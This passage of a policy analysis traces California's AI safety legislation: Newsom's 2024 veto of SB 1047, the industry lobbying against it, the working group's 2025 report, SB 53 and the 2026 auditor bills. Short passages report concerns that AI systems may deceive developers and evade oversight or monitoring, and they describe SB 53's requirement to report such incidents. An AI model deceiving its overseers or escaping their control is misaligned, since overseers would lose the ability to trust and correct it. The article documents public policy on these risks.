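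Regulating by use makes sense for software that screens job applicants. It does much less about the harms in SB 1047, because a person who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a virus isn't using it in a setting that a regulator could have marked as high-risk beforehand. The bill would have required developers to ask whether a model as a whole could cause a critical harm, rather than regulating its basic functions one at a time.

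Newsom came closest to the "science fiction" charge when he demanded evidence. He refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and wrote that a California-only law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Lofgren had made a similar complaint about evidence, as had founders and investors in their petition.

Newsom presumably didn't mean that the state should ignore future dangers, because an analysis of AI's trajectory would have to consider abilities that models don't have yet. His examples support this reading. He praised the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, for developing guidance on national security risks. He also counted threats to critical infrastructure among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that other bills addressed, and SB 1047 included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its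 critical harms. Supporters could add that the bill would have produced some of the evidence he wanted by requiring developers to test their models and record the results.

Finally, Newsom wanted rules that could "keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing thresholds, but Jeffries and Chau had objected to that power, so their position conflicted with Newsom's.

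In his letter, Newsom did not mention the opponents' favourite arguments about open-source AI, startups, developers' liability, the shutdown rule or interstate commerce. He mentioned innovation only in general terms, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### What Newsom rejected

Newsom wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He named nobody, but Midha had told founders in June that legislators were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". Newsom also disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. Lofgren had argued that the federal government was responsible for such dangers. Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

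He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for "bad actors". That last phrase could mean people who misuse AI, whom Midha had wanted to penalize, or careless developers, whom Wiener had wanted to penalize, so either could have cited Newsom in support.

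Some of this was courtesy. A Democratic governor has little reason to insult a Democratic senator, and Andreessen Horowitz had been just as polite about Wiener's intentions. But Newsom could have been polite without accepting the bill's main premise or promising to act on it.

### "Chilling effect" at Dreamforce

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom talked about SB 1047 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He said he hadn't yet decided whether to sign it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future*. His worry was mostly economic. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness, and described some other AI bills on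 his desk as "more surgical".

Covington & Burling report more of Newsom's remark about a chilling effect, which he feared "particularly in the open source community". Harm to open source had been the opponents' most prominent argument. Newsom made that argument to a technology audience and then left it out of the veto message.

Bloomberg also reported that Newsom was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of how Newsom put it, but the distinction resembles one that opponents had drawn. Midha had called the safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical". "Hypothetical" is close to "theoretical" but much milder than "science fiction". It means only that nobody has yet demonstrated the danger, and people often insure against such dangers, whereas "science fiction" implies that somebody made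 the danger up.

Newsom had also asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, a question Midha thought he had already answered. The question favoured the bill's opponents, because a harm that only a future model could cause cannot be demonstrated in advance. In the veto message, Newsom kept the phrase "demonstrable risks" but dropped the word "hypothetical".

### The month of lobbying

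Newsom had the bill for about a month, and Fortune (2024) described intense lobbying by the technology industry. On 6 September a business coalition asked him for a veto in a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). The coalition agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "are critical", but objected to "unrealistic guarantees", kill switches, the checks that computing companies would have to make on their customers, and liability "regardless of culpability". The last objection was wrong about the final text, under which a developer would have been liable only for failing to take reasonable care or breaking another duty.

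A second coalition argued that the bill would bring stagnation. In its letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the coalition warned against following Europe and cited Gerard de Graaf, an EU official who had called SB 1047 essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. The founders' petition reached Newsom the same month. Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress had already publicly opposed the bill.

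Supporters also lobbied Newsom publicly, including the AI companies' employees and the entertainers, but only the opponents included a former Speaker of the House from his own party. Letters and petitions don't show what donors, investors or paid lobbyists told Newsom or his staff in private. Many of the bill's supporters suspected that this private lobbying had mattered.

### Pretext or not

In a statement after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office listed Newsom's criticisms and pointed out that they conflicted, since they faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much. Wiener didn't accuse Newsom of lying about his reasons. Mowshowitz answered the veto letter line by line on his blog, TheZvi. Newsom had written that developers would need "certain safeguards and policies", and Mowshowitz replied that this mostly meant having a policy, telling the state what it was, and following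 it. If he was right, Newsom's phrase "stringent standards" was a considerable exaggeration.

Conflicting reasons are a common sign that a decision was made for a different reason, and Newsom had one. He had told a room full of technology workers that he feared losing the industry. A politician who vetoes a bill for that reason, with wealthy donors on the same side, would rather say the bill was too weak, and the complaint about small models gave Newsom a good way to say so.

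There are also good reasons to believe him. He had voiced doubts in May, before either firm published its open letter, when he told lawmakers not to "chase a shiny object". His veto letter mentions more than a dozen AI bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days, so he wasn't giving the industry everything it wanted. If he had only wanted to help the bill's opponents, he could have repeated their arguments about startups and open source without contradicting the people who saw no problem. He may also have believed every reason he gave but cared most about one he mentioned only briefly, the effect on California's economy.

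Whichever account is right, neither the letter nor the lobbying shows that talk of doomers or cults caused the veto. The coalitions that wrote to Newsom complained about liability, competitiveness and the shutdown rule. Nobody has produced a draft, staff memo or interview in which Newsom or an adviser cited the backers' worldview as a reason for the veto. He had plenty of other possible reasons, including opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Pelosi.

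The rhetoric could have helped indirectly, by making the bill seem slightly disreputable to people who then spoke to Newsom about other things. Such an effect would leave almost no evidence, so the lack of it doesn't rule the effect out. The description was still in use after the veto. *California's newly signed AI law*, a news article about Wiener's next bill, stated as fact that the safety advocates behind SB 1047 had drawn on "tropes from science fiction".

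### The working group's report

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state with AI rules. Fei-Fei Li, the best known of them, led the effort with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who runs the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047 and had a tie to Andreessen Horowitz, so the bill's supporters had reason to expect a report that would play down AI regulation.

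The working group published its report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of Wiener's second attempt, quotes the report at length. The group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and it favoured a system for reporting dangerous incidents. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning about companies that keep their research on risks to themselves.

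The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It thought no single measure, such as computing power, was adequate by itself, and it wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the measure and the cutoff. It also advised them to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. SB 1047's exception for information available elsewhere was based on much the same idea.

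In its most surprising passage, the group wrote that sufficiently capable AI systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including getting around the mechanisms that oversee them. In August 2024, Ball had listed deceptive alignment among the ideas on which the doomers had built their "parallel universe". Ten months later, the group, which the governor had chosen and one of the bill's most prominent opponents helped lead, treated a closely related idea as a reason for oversight. The group didn't say that such deception was likely or that it would lead to extinction, so the passage doesn't vindicate Hendrycks's more extreme fears, but it does show that the concern had become respectable.

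### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, plus costly fine-tuning | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
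| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
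| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. A first violation involving a $150 million model could have cost the developer $15 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have barred the release of some dangerous models, whereas SB 53 lets the developer decide what to do, as long as it publishes its approach, follows it and doesn't make misleading statements about the danger. Penalties are easier to incur under SB 53 in only one respect. A large developer can owe one merely for failing to publish a document, while fines for safety violations under SB 1047 required actual harm or an imminent threat.

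Yet SB 53 refers more explicitly than SB 1047 to the fears that critics had mocked as science fiction. Its findings list "loss of control", a phrase SB 1047 never used, as a possible catastrophe alongside AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can come from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

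The new law also does not meet several of the criteria Newsom set in his veto message. It still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and still ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, but left that to future legislation. The law is also arguably less adaptable than SB 1047, because no agency can reset the threshold, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

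SB 53 most clearly met the requirement about evidence. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office called the working group's report an "empirical, science-based analysis" and presented the law as a response to it. Newsom may also have changed his mind as models improved, since the findings cite recent advances in AI as a reason for acting.

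But the simplest explanation is that he cared more about how much the state demanded of developers than about how it measured their models. A crude threshold does less damage when a company it covers has to publish documents than when the company has to pay for audits and answer for catastrophes in court. This partly supports the suspicion of the bill's supporters, because the argument about size evidently wasn't the obstacle that the veto message made it seem. It also counts against the idea that Newsom thought the risks were imaginary. Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law would help the state protect "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security", and offered it as a blueprint for others while the country lacked national safety standards.

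Wiener had to make major concessions along the way. In the summer of 2025, the bill still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September he had dropped that requirement. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large company from $100 million to $500 million.

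### How the firms responded to SB 53

Andreessen Horowitz criticised SB 53 more mildly than SB 1047. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer warned that many state AI bills, including proposals in California, risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, as *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reported. The firm had made the same argument to Wiener in August 2024.

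After the signing, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz granted that the law had "some thoughtful provisions", according to Tech Policy Press. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) quotes his warning that it "risks squeezing out startups". GovTech reported that he most feared the precedent of states taking the lead instead of the federal government. In these remarks, McCune didn't call the risks science fiction or mention the sponsors' beliefs.

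The warning about startups was weaker than in 2024. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a short report, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law's civil penalty for failing to publish or report applies only to larger developers. The fear of a patchwork of state laws was more reasonable, and Newsom partly shared it. In his signing message, he asked the legislature to align the law with any federal standards that matched its protections.

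The firm was still interested in the fight, though its language was milder. According to a New York Times report cited in *California’s newly signed AI law*, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta had pledged up to $200 million to two political funds that support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

No public statement by Y Combinator on SB 53 has turned up. In its September summary, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, along with three trade bodies that wanted further amendments. It named neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic supported the bill, apparently without the hesitation it had shown over SB 1047 in August 2024, though the committee's account is brief.

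### Independent auditors

Newsom returned to outside audits on 9 September 2026, when he signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029. Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they examine.

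Two years after the veto, California still had no compulsory audits. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which states that the law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The headline of Ramos's report on the signings, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, therefore overstates what the laws require.

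McNerney had first tried to give developers a reason to volunteer for certification. In an earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The legislature removed that presumption. A developer can now show a court that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

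Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". That seems right, since the state can hardly require companies to hire competent auditors before it knows which auditors are competent. The approach also addresses an objection Andreessen Horowitz raised in 2024, that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new laws a step in the right direction but would have preferred a federal requirement.

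Just after his bill passed its final Senate vote 37 to 0, McNerney said in his office's announcement that the most powerful AI systems, combined with AI agents, "pose real threats to humanity". Newsom used less dramatic language, but he asked the federal government for "robust, national regulations that match the urgency of this moment".
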